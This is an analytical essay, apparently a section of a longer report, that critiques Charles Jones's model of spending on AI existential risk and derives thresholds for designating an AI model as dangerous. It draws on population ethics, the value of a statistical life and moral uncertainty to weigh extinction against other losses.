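In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much a society that is going to develop AI anyway should spend to make it safer. He begins with a comparison to COVID-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and many experts think that the catastrophic risk from AI is at least that large. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If spending could remove the whole risk, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year for two decades.

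In Jones's model, a typical person divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. There is one chance of extinction, δ(x), at the end of a period of T years, and it falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here V is the wellbeing in the rest of the person's life after the period, and β discounts it to the present. The best choice satisfies

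u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the wellbeing lost by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the expected wellbeing saved by spending that dollar on safety. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years at the average American's $56,000 a year. For a quick lower bound, Jones assumes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of income.

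The full calculation needs a curve for how the risk falls with spending. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline also assumes a ten-year period, sets η to 2, and gives future generations no weight. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

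Jones also tries a version with modest altruism, which adds one future generation as large as the present one. Each future life counts for twice as much as the remaining life of a present adult, because a newborn has about twice as long to live. This roughly triples the value at stake and raises spending to 29.5% of GDP.

| Change to Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
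| None | 15.8% |
| Risk without spending is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Nobody knows these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them from wide ranges, including 0% to 2% for the risk and 0% to 100% for the share of it that spending could remove. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, still with no weight on future generations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Changing the assumed risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to make zero the best level.

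These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and the main ones also appear in Jones's August slides. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

However, the spending figures are inconsistent with Jones's value of $10 million per life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, which is about $88,000 per person even if yearly income is only $56,000, the same as yearly consumption. The spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000, which is too little to justify the spending.

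The error seems to lie in the units of time. Jones's test for whether to spend anything is

ξ × T × WTP > 1,

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of removing all of it. At baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and WTP is 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the left side is 3. But spending for ten years also costs ten times as much as spending for one, so T should cancel. That leaves 0.3, or 0.4 without Jones's approximations, and the best policy at baseline is then to spend nothing. Most of the simulated cases would probably fall to zero too. With the same correction, counting one future generation brings the best spending back to a few percent of GDP.

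The correction does not affect the value of removing a risk, which is what matters for C_FN, or show that all spending on AI safety is wasteful. In the August slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, about a third of 1% of US GDP, "straightforward to justify". With 340 million Americans and a value of $10 million per life, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 34,000. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $100 billion would lower it by about 1 in 83,000, but that curve is a guess. It assumes that the first precautions are only slightly more cost-effective than later ones. A society that has spent little so far may still have cheap and effective options.

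### From spending to designation

A developer with a test result has a narrower question than a government with a budget. The developer must decide whether to designate one particular model. In symbols, the cost of a miss is

C_FN = L × p × d,

where L is the loss from the catastrophe, p the chance that a miss leads to it and d the share of that chance that designation would remove. The running example uses $8,000 trillion for L and 1 in 10,000 for p × d.

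Cost-benefit models are most useful for estimating L, which is large even for a government that ignores everyone abroad. The deaths of 330 million Americans at $7 million each would cost $2,310 trillion. If the other numbers in the running example stay the same, C_FN is $231 billion, K is about 12 and q* is 8%. At Jones's $10 million per life, q* falls to 5.7%.

These models are much less useful for estimating p. Jones's 1% covers every way AI might cause extinction over a decade, including some that involve AI models already known to be dangerous. Estimating p from that figure requires estimating how much of the risk comes from missed capabilities and dividing it among them. If the whole 1% came equally from 20 missed capabilities, each would add a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction. If designation removed half of that, C_FN would be $2 trillion and q* would be 1%. With 200 missed capabilities,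 q* would be 9%. Surveys that ask experts for the total risk from AI can't settle whether 20 or 200 is closer.

| Avoidable chance of extinction from one miss (p × d) | C_FN | K | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $8 trillion | 400 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $800 billion | 40 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $80 billion | 4 | 20% |
| 1 in 1 million | $8 billion | 0.4 | 71% |

The two errors are equally costly at 1 in 400,000. Below that, the deaths of people alive today no longer justify acting on suspicion alone, although they would still justify designating a clearly dangerous model.

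The total risk is uncertain. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and uses a lower figure to be conservative. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who commented on the paper, warns that question wording and the ease of imagining vivid disasters can distort such answers. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari also raises the possibility of choosing the option that works best under the worst plausible probability. A developer who thought that p × d lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 would then use a threshold of 0.25%. Under this rule, the threshold depends on the most pessimistic estimate, even if the evidence for that estimate is weak.

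The effectiveness of designation, d, also differs from that of spending in general. Jones's curve describes money spread over the whole problem. At baseline, the first $20 billion of American spending would lower the risk by about 1 in 400,000. In the running example, $20 billion spent on a model that really is dangerous removes a risk of 1 in 10,000, about forty times as much. A precaution aimed at one suspect model can therefore be worthwhile when general spending is not, if the tests identify the right models and the safeguards work.

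Lashkari also objects that most proposals for reducing AI risk slow the development of AI, while Jones's model assumes that people can buy safety without affecting the income from AI. This objection matters more for designation than for research budgets, because delaying a release clearly does affect that income. The cost of a false alarm should then include some of the lost benefits of AI, so $20 billion may be too low.

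A disagreement about stakes that would only moderately change a safety budget can greatly change which models a developer designates. In Jones's model, roughly tripling the value at stake less than doubles spending, because each additional dollar removes less risk and people feel the loss of income more. Designation is a yes-or-no choice at a given cost, so tripling C_FN cuts the threshold from 2.4% to 0.8%.

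### Valuing everyone's death from small risks

To estimate the value of a statistical life, researchers ask people, for example, what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, or measure how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) describes the result as a local measure, meaning that it applies to small changes in risk. Someone might pay proportionally much more to avoid certain death. The measure also gives strange totals for whole populations. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth more than a century of US GDP, which they could never pay.

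This is less of a problem for the running example than it seems. Martin and Pindyck defend using the measure for pandemics because even a severe one gives each person only a small chance of dying. Likewise, a missed capability exposes each person to an avoidable risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the size of risk that researchers often ask about. Applying the measure to Jones's 1% requires extrapolating further from those risks.

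Lashkari and Judith Chevalier, an economist who also commented on Jones's paper, both raise the harder question of whether the death of everyone is only as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at what the United States has spent on defence against asteroids, another threat to everyone. By Chevalier's rough calculation, ten years of this spending, generously put at $3 billion, lowered the chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population in a decade by 12 in a million. This implies a value of about $750,000 per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark.

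The figure is too low to reflect what the lives are worth. In a 2023 survey, 60% of American adults thought that asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought that NASA shouldn't do it at all, so the low spending is little evidence that people don't care. They may be unable to tell whether spending is adequate when the probability of an impact is so small. Each country can also leave the work to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects every country. Chevalier expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that holds back also gives up immediate economic gains.

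Even so, using the asteroid figure of $750,000 per life would change little here. C_FN would fall from $800 billion to $600 billion, and q* would rise from 2.4% to 3.2%. The running example already uses a value of life far below the American one, as a world average should.

### Several catastrophes at once

So far, each calculation has compared one precaution with doing nothing. But governments and developers face several dangers at once, and Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should sometimes choose not to avert a catastrophe, even when averting it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

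Their simplest example has two future catastrophes, each of which will certainly halve consumption. People consume 1 unit today and would consume 1 unit later if neither catastrophe happened. With an η of 2, they would give up 40% of consumption, now and later, to avert one catastrophe. They would give up only 60% to avert both, because sacrifices hurt more as people get poorer. If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, each passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But total wellbeing is −5.00 if they avert neither, −4.62 if they avert one and −4.73 if they avert both. (The formula makes wellbeing negative, but higher is still better.) The best choice is to avert only one.

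For the general rule, let w_i be the largest share of consumption that people would permanently give up to avert catastrophe i alone, and τ_i the share that averting it actually costs. Define the benefit and cost in terms of wellbeing as

b_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1 and k_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−η) − 1.

For η above 1, society should choose the set of catastrophes that makes

(1 + sum of the b_i) / (product of the (1 + k_i))

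as large as possible. The benefits add up while the costs multiply. With two catastrophes, if society is certain to avert the first, it should avert the second only when b_2/k_2 is greater than 1 + b_1. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require only that b_2/k_2 is greater than 1.

Many small dangers can add up to the same problem. If people would give up 2% of consumption to avert each one, and averting each costs 1.5%, they should avert only 17 of them when η is 2 and only 6 when η is 4, however many there are. A government also can't start with the most worthwhile project and work down the list. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples with three catastrophes, the best policy is to avert two and leave the third, even though the third is the best one to avert on its own.

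They also try rough numbers for seven real dangers, guessing that averting each would permanently cost between 1% and 4% of consumption. With an η of 2, society should avert five of them, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With an η of 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The inputs are too speculative to guide policy, but the different results show how much a choice between large projects can depend on η.

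For capability thresholds, the interaction matters only if the total cost is large. A developer that sets separate thresholds for biological weapons, hacking and other dangers could raise a false alarm under each without making the world noticeably poorer. About a hundred false alarms a year, at $20 billion each, would cost 2% of world output, which is comparable to the costs in Martin and Pindyck's list. A permanent ban on advanced AI could cost that much or more, so a government should assess it together with its other large precautions.

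Shared safeguards are a more immediate reason to set thresholds together. Martin and Pindyck treat two catastrophes as one when the same policy averts both. Suppose a model has a 1.5% chance of having a dangerous biological capability and, independently, a 1.5% chance of having a dangerous hacking capability. Missing either one would cost $800 billion, and a single $20 billion delay would protect against both. The expected cost is $24 billion if the developer releases the model without safeguards and $19.4 billion if it delays, so it should delay. A developer who compared each 1.5% chance separately with a 2.4% threshold would release the model.

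## What extinction adds to the deaths of present people

The $800 billion cost of a missed capability is based on treating extinction as 8 billion deaths and nothing more. By that measure, a catastrophe with 80 million survivors is 99% as bad as one with none. Many philosophers think this greatly understates how bad extinction would be, but they disagree about why, and the designation threshold can change by a factor of more than twenty depending on which explanation one accepts.

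### Parfit's comparison

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the larger difference between peace and the 99% war, but thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion. If that possible history were a day, civilization so far would fill a fraction of a second.

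Classical utilitarians could accept that extinction is worse than the deaths of present people alone, because it would also prevent future happiness. People with very different views could accept this too if they care more about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world, since the highest achievements in these probably lie in future centuries. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, adds that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, with the difference that others will outlive them.

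The *future multiplier*, M, is the loss from extinction with future generations counted, divided by the loss to present people alone. Let the deaths of everyone now alive count as a loss of 1, and suppose that the survivors of a war that kills 99% of people rebuild quickly. The loss from the war is then 0.99, and the loss from extinction is M. Parfit holds that the difference between the war and extinction is greater than the difference between peace and the war. Anyone who agrees must put M − 0.99 above 0.99, so M must be above 1.98.

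Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three groups, and each implies a range for M. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so M is 1. "Further-loss" views put M above 1. On "pro-extinctionist" views, the end of humanity would be an improvement, so M is below 1 and possibly below zero.

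### How people judge extinction

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports that 78% of 183 Americans surveyed said extinction would be bad. British participants were asked to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, also said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

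A catastrophe that kills 80% of people, rather than Parfit's 99%, makes recovery more believable and the first difference, between no catastrophe and a partial one, smaller. Both changes should favour Parfit's answer that the second difference, between a partial catastrophe and extinction, is greater, but only 23% of the British participants gave that answer.

Other participants were randomly assigned to different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future if anyone survived. Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with the American public and repeated two of the versions with Oxford students and with people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

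| Share who thought the second difference greater | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long run unless something prompts them to think about it. The zebra results fit this conclusion well, but the sterility results fit it less well because the difference from the basic version narrowly missed statistical significance among Americans. The reminder results are hard to interpret because the reminder tells people what to think about, and even then half of the British group didn't change sides. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat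 more likely to agree with Parfit, though this doesn't show that his view is correct.

If a catastrophe kills 80% of people, agreeing with Parfit requires an M above 1.6. Most people's unprompted answers therefore suggest an M between 1 and 1.6, or a threshold between 1.5% and 2.4% in the running example. This assumes they were weighing the outcomes in roughly these terms.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, again found that most people think extinction would be bad, this time in newer American and Chinese samples. They did not rerun the comparison between 80% and 100%. Between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, a little below the earlier 78%, perhaps because the new question also offered "neither good nor bad", which 21% to 27% chose. The reasons Americans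 endorsed most strongly were two that go beyond the deaths of present people, the loss of all human progress and the duty to protect future generations, along with the pain of those who die.

It would be hard to get a value of M from such surveys. The median American in one sample wanted 11% of the world's income to go to reducing extinction risk, yet another sample ranked the cause below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a further experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be before it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20%. Among those who had first considered a risk to a single city of a million people, it fell to 9.5%, though their actual priorities didn't change.

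### The total view

On the total view, an outcome is better, other things equal, the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of additional people. To find M, suppose that N people are alive at any time, that each has wellbeing w per year, and that later wellbeing loses weight at the yearly rate r. (Because r here applies to wellbeing and not to money, it contains no growth discounting.) If humanity ends today, the total loss is

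∫ N w e^(−rt) dt = N w / r.

People now alive would have died eventually anyway. If a constant share m of them dies each year, N e^(−mt) are left after t years, and the loss to them alone is

∫ N w e^(−mt) e^(−rt) dt = N w / (m + r).

Dividing the first loss by the second gives

M = (m + r) / r = 1 + m/r.

An m of 2.5% implies that present people will live 40 more years on average. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* uses a rougher method, subtracting the world's mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5 to get 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in all. The 32.5-year figure is probably too low, because someone who has already reached 38 can expect to live past 70.5. Using it instead of 40 years would raise M only slightly, from 3.5 to 4.1 at a discount rate of 1%.

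The next table applies M to the running example and keeps the value of a present life at $1 million throughout.

| Yearly discount on wellbeing, r | M | K | q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future people not counted | 1 | 40 | 2.4% |
| 3% | 1.8 | 73 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 3.5 | 140 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 1,040 | 0.1% |
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 0% |

At zero, M grows without limit unless the calculation also allows for the chance that something else will end humanity.

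Pure time preference matters far more here than it did for deaths in the next ten years. Setting r to the surveyed economists' median ρ of 0.5% gives an M of 6, while the philosophers' median of 0.075% gives an M of 34. M also depends on population growth. At an r of 1%, M is 7 if the population grows by 0.5% a year and 2.3 if it shrinks by 0.5% a year.

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 1986) presents the best-known problem for the total view. It compares two rates of population growth, where faster growth leads to more people, all of them worse off. If greater numbers can always make up for lower quality of life, then some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the *Repugnant Conclusion*.

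Parfit showed that an obvious repair, capping the value of numbers, also fails. Under such a cap, once enough happy people are alive in some period, more of them add nothing. But the badness of suffering can't plausibly have a cap, since one more person in agony is bad however many others there are. Imagine a vast number of people with excellent lives, except that one in every ten billion has a disease that makes life not worth living. If ten billion live in each of many centuries, the outcome counts as very good. If everyone lives in the same century, the happy lives reach the cap while the suffering keeps adding up, so the outcome counts as very bad, even though the lives are identical. Parfit called this the *Absurd Conclusion* and could not accept it.

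A defender of the total view can answer that rival views have conclusions just as bad. The Repugnant Conclusion is also less of a worry for extinction than for population policy, because preventing extinction doesn't require anyone to accept a worse life so that more people can exist. Even a cap on how much each century can count would leave M unchanged, as long as a population of 8 billion falls below the cap.

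### Person-affecting views and the asymmetry

The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that we have moral reasons to make people happy but none to create happy people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. Extinction isn't worse for people who never come to exist, so M is 1 on this view. Many people seem to have some sympathy for it. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

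The main difficulty is that our choices affect who will exist. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, the tank leaks and kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have been born either way, so the technician's negligence made them worse off. But if a country instead causes the same disaster by choosing a risky energy policy, that policy changes who meets whom and when they have children over those two centuries. The victims would never have existed under the safer policy, so if their lives were worth living, the risky policy was not worse for anyone.

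Parfit still thought the choice was wrong, and called the puzzle the *Non-Identity Problem*. He suggested hiding the problem, if possible, from the people who decide on nuclear energy, because he thought they would decide better if they falsely believed that the victims would be worse off.

Delaying a widely used AI model would also change who is born. This hardly matters for a catastrophe in ten years, because most of the victims are alive now. In a catastrophe a century from now, nearly all the victims would be people whose existence depended on earlier choices. A strict person-affecting view would then put C_FN close to zero, and the developer would have almost no reason to designate even a model that was certainly dangerous.

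One response is that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people are worse off is worse, whoever they are. Parfit accepted this principle, under which the risky energy policy is the worse choice. The principle doesn't apply to extinction, because extinction changes how many people will live, so someone can accept the principle and still hold that M is 1.

Most people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it would be wrong to have a child who would only suffer. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the *asymmetry*. Taken literally, it means that future lives can only count against humanity's survival. Suppose that 1% of future lives are as bad as an ordinary life is good, and that happy lives count for nothing. Then M = 1 − 0.01 × m/r, which is 0.75 when r is 0.1%. When r is 0.01%, M is −1.5, which implies that killing everyone would be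 an improvement.

Defenders can reply that happy lives may offset miserable ones without adding value beyond that. This restores an M of 1 as long as most future lives are good. But it oddly implies that a happy life has value only while there is misery left to offset.

Neutrality is also hard to define. It has to mean that adding a person and not adding one are not precisely comparable. If it meant that they were exactly equally good, adding a moderately happy person and adding a very happy one would also be equally good, although the second is plainly better. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, discusses an objection by the philosopher John Broome, who calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". If a change adds people and also harms someone, the imprecision about the added people can mean that the change as a whole is not worse, despite the harm. Applied to extinction, neutrality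 about the missing generations could mean that extinction is not worse than survival, despite 8 billion deaths.

### Critical-level views

A compromise is to count additional lives only to the extent that they rise above some positive level of wellbeing. Lives below this *critical level* make the outcome worse, even if they are worth living. A huge population of barely good lives then has negative value, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. If c is the critical level, expressed per year of life, the multiplier becomes

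M = 1 + (1 − c/w) × m/r.

If c is 80% of average wellbeing and r is 0.1%, M is 6 and the threshold is 0.4%. If c is instead 120% of average wellbeing, M is −4 and extinction counts as a benefit. A developer who uses a critical level therefore needs to know how good future lives will be relative to that level, which nobody knows how to set.

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius raised another objection. On this view, adding a few people in torment can be better than adding a great many whose lives are worth living but below the critical level. Defenders can lower the level to make such cases rarer, but this brings them closer to the Repugnant Conclusion. They can also point to Arrhenius's own proofs that no theory of population ethics satisfies every condition that seems obvious. Those proofs weaken the objection, but they don't make it easier to choose a critical level.

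### Reasons that do not depend on added wellbeing

Someone can think that extinction is worse than 8 billion deaths without thinking that extra people make the world better. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined a world in which everyone lives out a normal life but no more children are born. He expected that many present activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. If the value of our own projects depends on people living after us, extinction harms present people by making their projects less valuable as well as by shortening their lives.

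If everyone dies at once, however, nobody is left to find anything pointless. Scheffler's defenders could answer that a person's project can fail without that person finding out. Even then, the loss falls on present people and is unlikely to exceed the value of their remaining lives, so this reason alone would probably not raise M to 2.

The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Handfield accepts that there may be impartial reasons too, but expects these will eventually favour ending the species sooner.

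Frick argues that humanity is valuable in itself, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. This gives people a reason to prevent extinction, but not to make the population as large as possible. *‘Humanity’* questions what would have to survive, since people often talk about humanity as a kind of corporate entity, separate from its members. It is unclear, for example, whether a thousand people in a bunker would be enough. But humanity is clearly gone once everyone is dead, even if cases like the bunker are vague.

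It is harder to say how large this value is. If humanity as such matters as much as the lives of everyone now alive, M is 2 and the threshold is 1.2%. If it matters ten times as much, M is 11 and the threshold is 0.2%. The idea that humanity is worth sustaining gives no reason to prefer either figure.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns rejects such additions. She starts from contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On her view, people who never exist have no complaint, and neither does civilization, so causing extinction is wrong only because of the pain, early death and distress of people who do exist. It follows that extinction would wrong nobody if everyone freely chose not to have children, a conclusion many people find hard to accept. In one study by Coleman and colleagues, American participants tended to consider extinction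 bad even without suffering.

Finneron-Burns could reply that an outcome can be bad even if no one acted wrongly. That is a good defence of contractualism, but C_FN measures how bad an outcome is, so a theory about wrong acts may not determine the value of M.

### When the right view is uncertain

A decision-maker who finds none of these views certain could average them. Suppose that the total view has probability p and a person-affecting view has the rest, and that a present death is equally bad on both. The expected multiplier is then

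M = 1 + p × m/r.

With p at 10% and r at 0.1%, M is 3.5 and the threshold is 0.7%, a compromise between 2.4% and 0.1%. But if r falls to 0.001%, M rises to 251 and the threshold drops to 0.01%, even though the decision-maker still thinks the total view is 90% likely to be wrong. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in 2017 that this happens generally. As the number of lives at stake grows, people who maximize expected moral value end up acting on the total view or a critical-level view, however little they believe it.

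This result depends on how the views share a scale. Treating a present death as equally bad on both views seems natural, because it is something they agree on. One could instead treat extinction as equally bad on both, so that a believer in the total view cares less about everything else, including the cost of a false alarm. With p at 10% and M at 26 on the total view, the expected cost of a false alarm is then

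0.9 × $20 billion + 0.1 × $20 billion / 26 = $18.1 billion.

The cost of a miss stays at $800 billion, so K is 44 and q* is 2.2%. On this second scale, the total view could never dominate, because the threshold wouldn't fall below 2.2% even if M were infinite. No neutral fact about morality seems to favour either scale.

Other methods avoid the problem by not averaging the views. A decision-maker could follow the single most likely view, which makes M equal to 1 here but ignores the total view until its probability reaches 50%, when the threshold jumps. Or the decision-maker could model the views as parties bargaining in a parliament, with seats in proportion to their probability. A small party that cared above all about extinction might then trade away its votes on other matters to win stronger precautions. However, the threshold would depend on the bargaining rules.

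At moderate discount rates, the choice of method changes the threshold by a factor of about three, from 0.7% to 2.2%. The plausible range for the chance of catastrophe is much wider, so that uncertainty matters more than the choice of method.

### Capabilities with the same death toll

A single M doesn't fit every dangerous capability. Suppose that missing one capability adds an avoidable 1-in-5,000 chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity, after which the survivors recover. Missing another adds an avoidable 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies. Each adds 800,000 expected deaths, so counting only present people's deaths gives both capabilities a K of 40 and a threshold of 2.4%.

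The pandemic also prevents some future lives, because many of the dead would have had children. If the gap in population closes at a yearly rate s, then the same calculation as before gives

M = (m + r) / (s + r).

Extinction is the case where s is zero. An s of 1% means that the gap halves about every 70 years.

| Yearly discount on wellbeing, r | M, survivors recover | q*, survivors recover | M, extinction | q*, extinction |
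|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.4 | 1.8% | 1.8 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.8 | 1.4% | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1.0% | 26 | 0.1% |
| 0% | 2.5 | 1.0% | no limit | 0% |

At a discount rate of 3%, the two capabilities need similar thresholds. At 0.1%, the threshold for the capability that could cause extinction is about a tenth of the threshold for the other. At this lower rate, a developer who thought there was a 0.5% chance that a model had each capability should designate it for the extinction capability but not for the other.

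The survivors may have no more children, though, in which case humanity would die out with them. When r is 0.1%, that outcome is 51 times as bad as the pandemic deaths alone. A 5% chance of it would raise the average M from 2.4 to 4.8 and lower the threshold from 1.0% to 0.5%. For a biological or nuclear danger, evidence about whether society could rebuild can therefore matter as much as evidence about the death toll.

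Advanced AI could also cause a permanent loss of human control in which few people die. Shulman and Thornley use Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which covers this case. A developer that counted only present deaths would estimate the harm as near zero and have no reason to act.

Counting present people's wellbeing helps only a little. Suppose a missed capability adds an avoidable 1-in-10,000 chance of permanently losing control, which would make everyone's life, now and in future, 10% worse. The loss to present people is a tenth of the loss from their deaths, so C_FN is $80 billion, K is 4 and the threshold q* is 20%. If future people count as well, M multiplies this loss as it does for extinction, and q* falls to 6.7% when r is 1% and to just under 1% when r is 0.1%.

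The 10% is a guess, and some would call it far too low. People might be comfortable under such a system but have lost the ability to govern themselves, and anyone who values progress towards a just world would regard that as a very large loss. But if the AI systems that replaced humanity had good lives, a believer in the total view would have to subtract the value of those lives from the loss. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives no weight to the welfare of any post-human species and notes that the literature has given it virtually none.

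Surveys often don't separate death from disempowerment. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or humanity's permanent and severe disempowerment. Multiplying that 5% by 8 billion deaths would overstate the loss to present people, because an unknown share of the 5% is disempowerment.

### Pricing future lives like present ones

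Multiplying $800 billion by M puts the same dollar value on a future year of life as on a present one. *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) also counts future lives fully in its estimate for asteroid defence, which the Lifeboat Foundation reports as about $2.50 per life-year saved.

The figure of $2.50 per life-year assumes that humanity has an enormous future. An extinction-level impact has a yearly chance of roughly 1 in 100 million, so halving the risk for a century lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 2 million. For a $20 billion programme to cost $2.50 per life-year, humanity must have about 16 million billion life-years ahead of it, equivalent to a population of 10 billion lasting 1.6 million years. People now alive have only about 320 billion life-years left. If only those count, the programme costs $125,000 per life-year, well above the $50,000 limit that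 health analysts use.

Matheny also argued that asteroid defence would be worthwhile even if humanity had only a generation left. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes the estimate that ordinary values of a statistical life would in that case justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year. Extinction-level impacts alone can't account for this, because they cause about 80 expected deaths a year and each life would have to be worth at least $200 million. The estimate probably includes smaller asteroids, which hit the Earth much more often. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects* builds on Matheny's work and separates the objects by diameter, the best available guide to how much damage they would do.

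Putting a dollar value on all future lives can lead to absurd budgets. RealClearScience describes a calculation by the journalist Bryan Walsh in which every present and future life is worth $50,000. Extinction would then cost $150 quintillion, and it would make economic sense to spend up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy, to prevent an asteroid strike. But those two dollar amounts imply a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times the estimate above of 1 in 100 million. With that estimate, the budget would be $1.5 trillion, or nearly 2% of the world economy. Spending that much is possible, but it is still far more than anyone would agree to spend on asteroids.

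A better objection is that the prices come from decisions about people who already exist. A health system uses the limit of $50,000 per life-year to choose between treatments for present patients when it can't afford them all, and a value of a statistical life concerns people's own risk of dying. Neither measures what anyone would pay for additional people to exist. At $2.50 per life-year, preventing extinction would take priority over almost every medical treatment until it became 20,000 times more expensive, a result that nobody who set the $50,000 limit had in mind.

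Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should instead ask what present people are willing to pay for "pure longtermist goods". These goods, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild, do little for anyone now alive but improve humanity's prospects. Shulman and Thornley expect the cost to present people to be modest, which would keep M fairly close to 1. This bases M on real preferences, but it also means that future people count only as much as present people care about them. Someone who accepts the total view will think this leaves out most of what matters.

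If M were very large, a developer would designate every model it built. The $2.50 estimate is based on a future with 50,000 times as many life-years as present people have left. An M of 50,000 lowers the threshold in the running example to 1 in 2 million, and no test could show with that much confidence that a model is harmless. Even then, the developer wouldn't have to spend nine times the world's output, because a false alarm costs $20 billion however bad extinction is.

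## Future benefits lost through false alarms

So far, the running example has kept the cost of a false alarm at $20 billion, even when counting future people made a missed capability 26 times as costly. Keeping it fixed is reasonable if a false alarm means a few weeks of delay and some extra security work, but not if the delayed model would have made people permanently richer or healthier.

### Temporary and permanent losses

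Counting future generations multiplies the loss from extinction by M = 1 + m/r, which is 3.5 at a discount rate r of 1% and 26 at 0.1%. The effect on the threshold depends on how much counting them also multiplies the loss from a false alarm.

A one-off cost falls on present people and has no multiplier, so K is 40 × M, as in the previous section.

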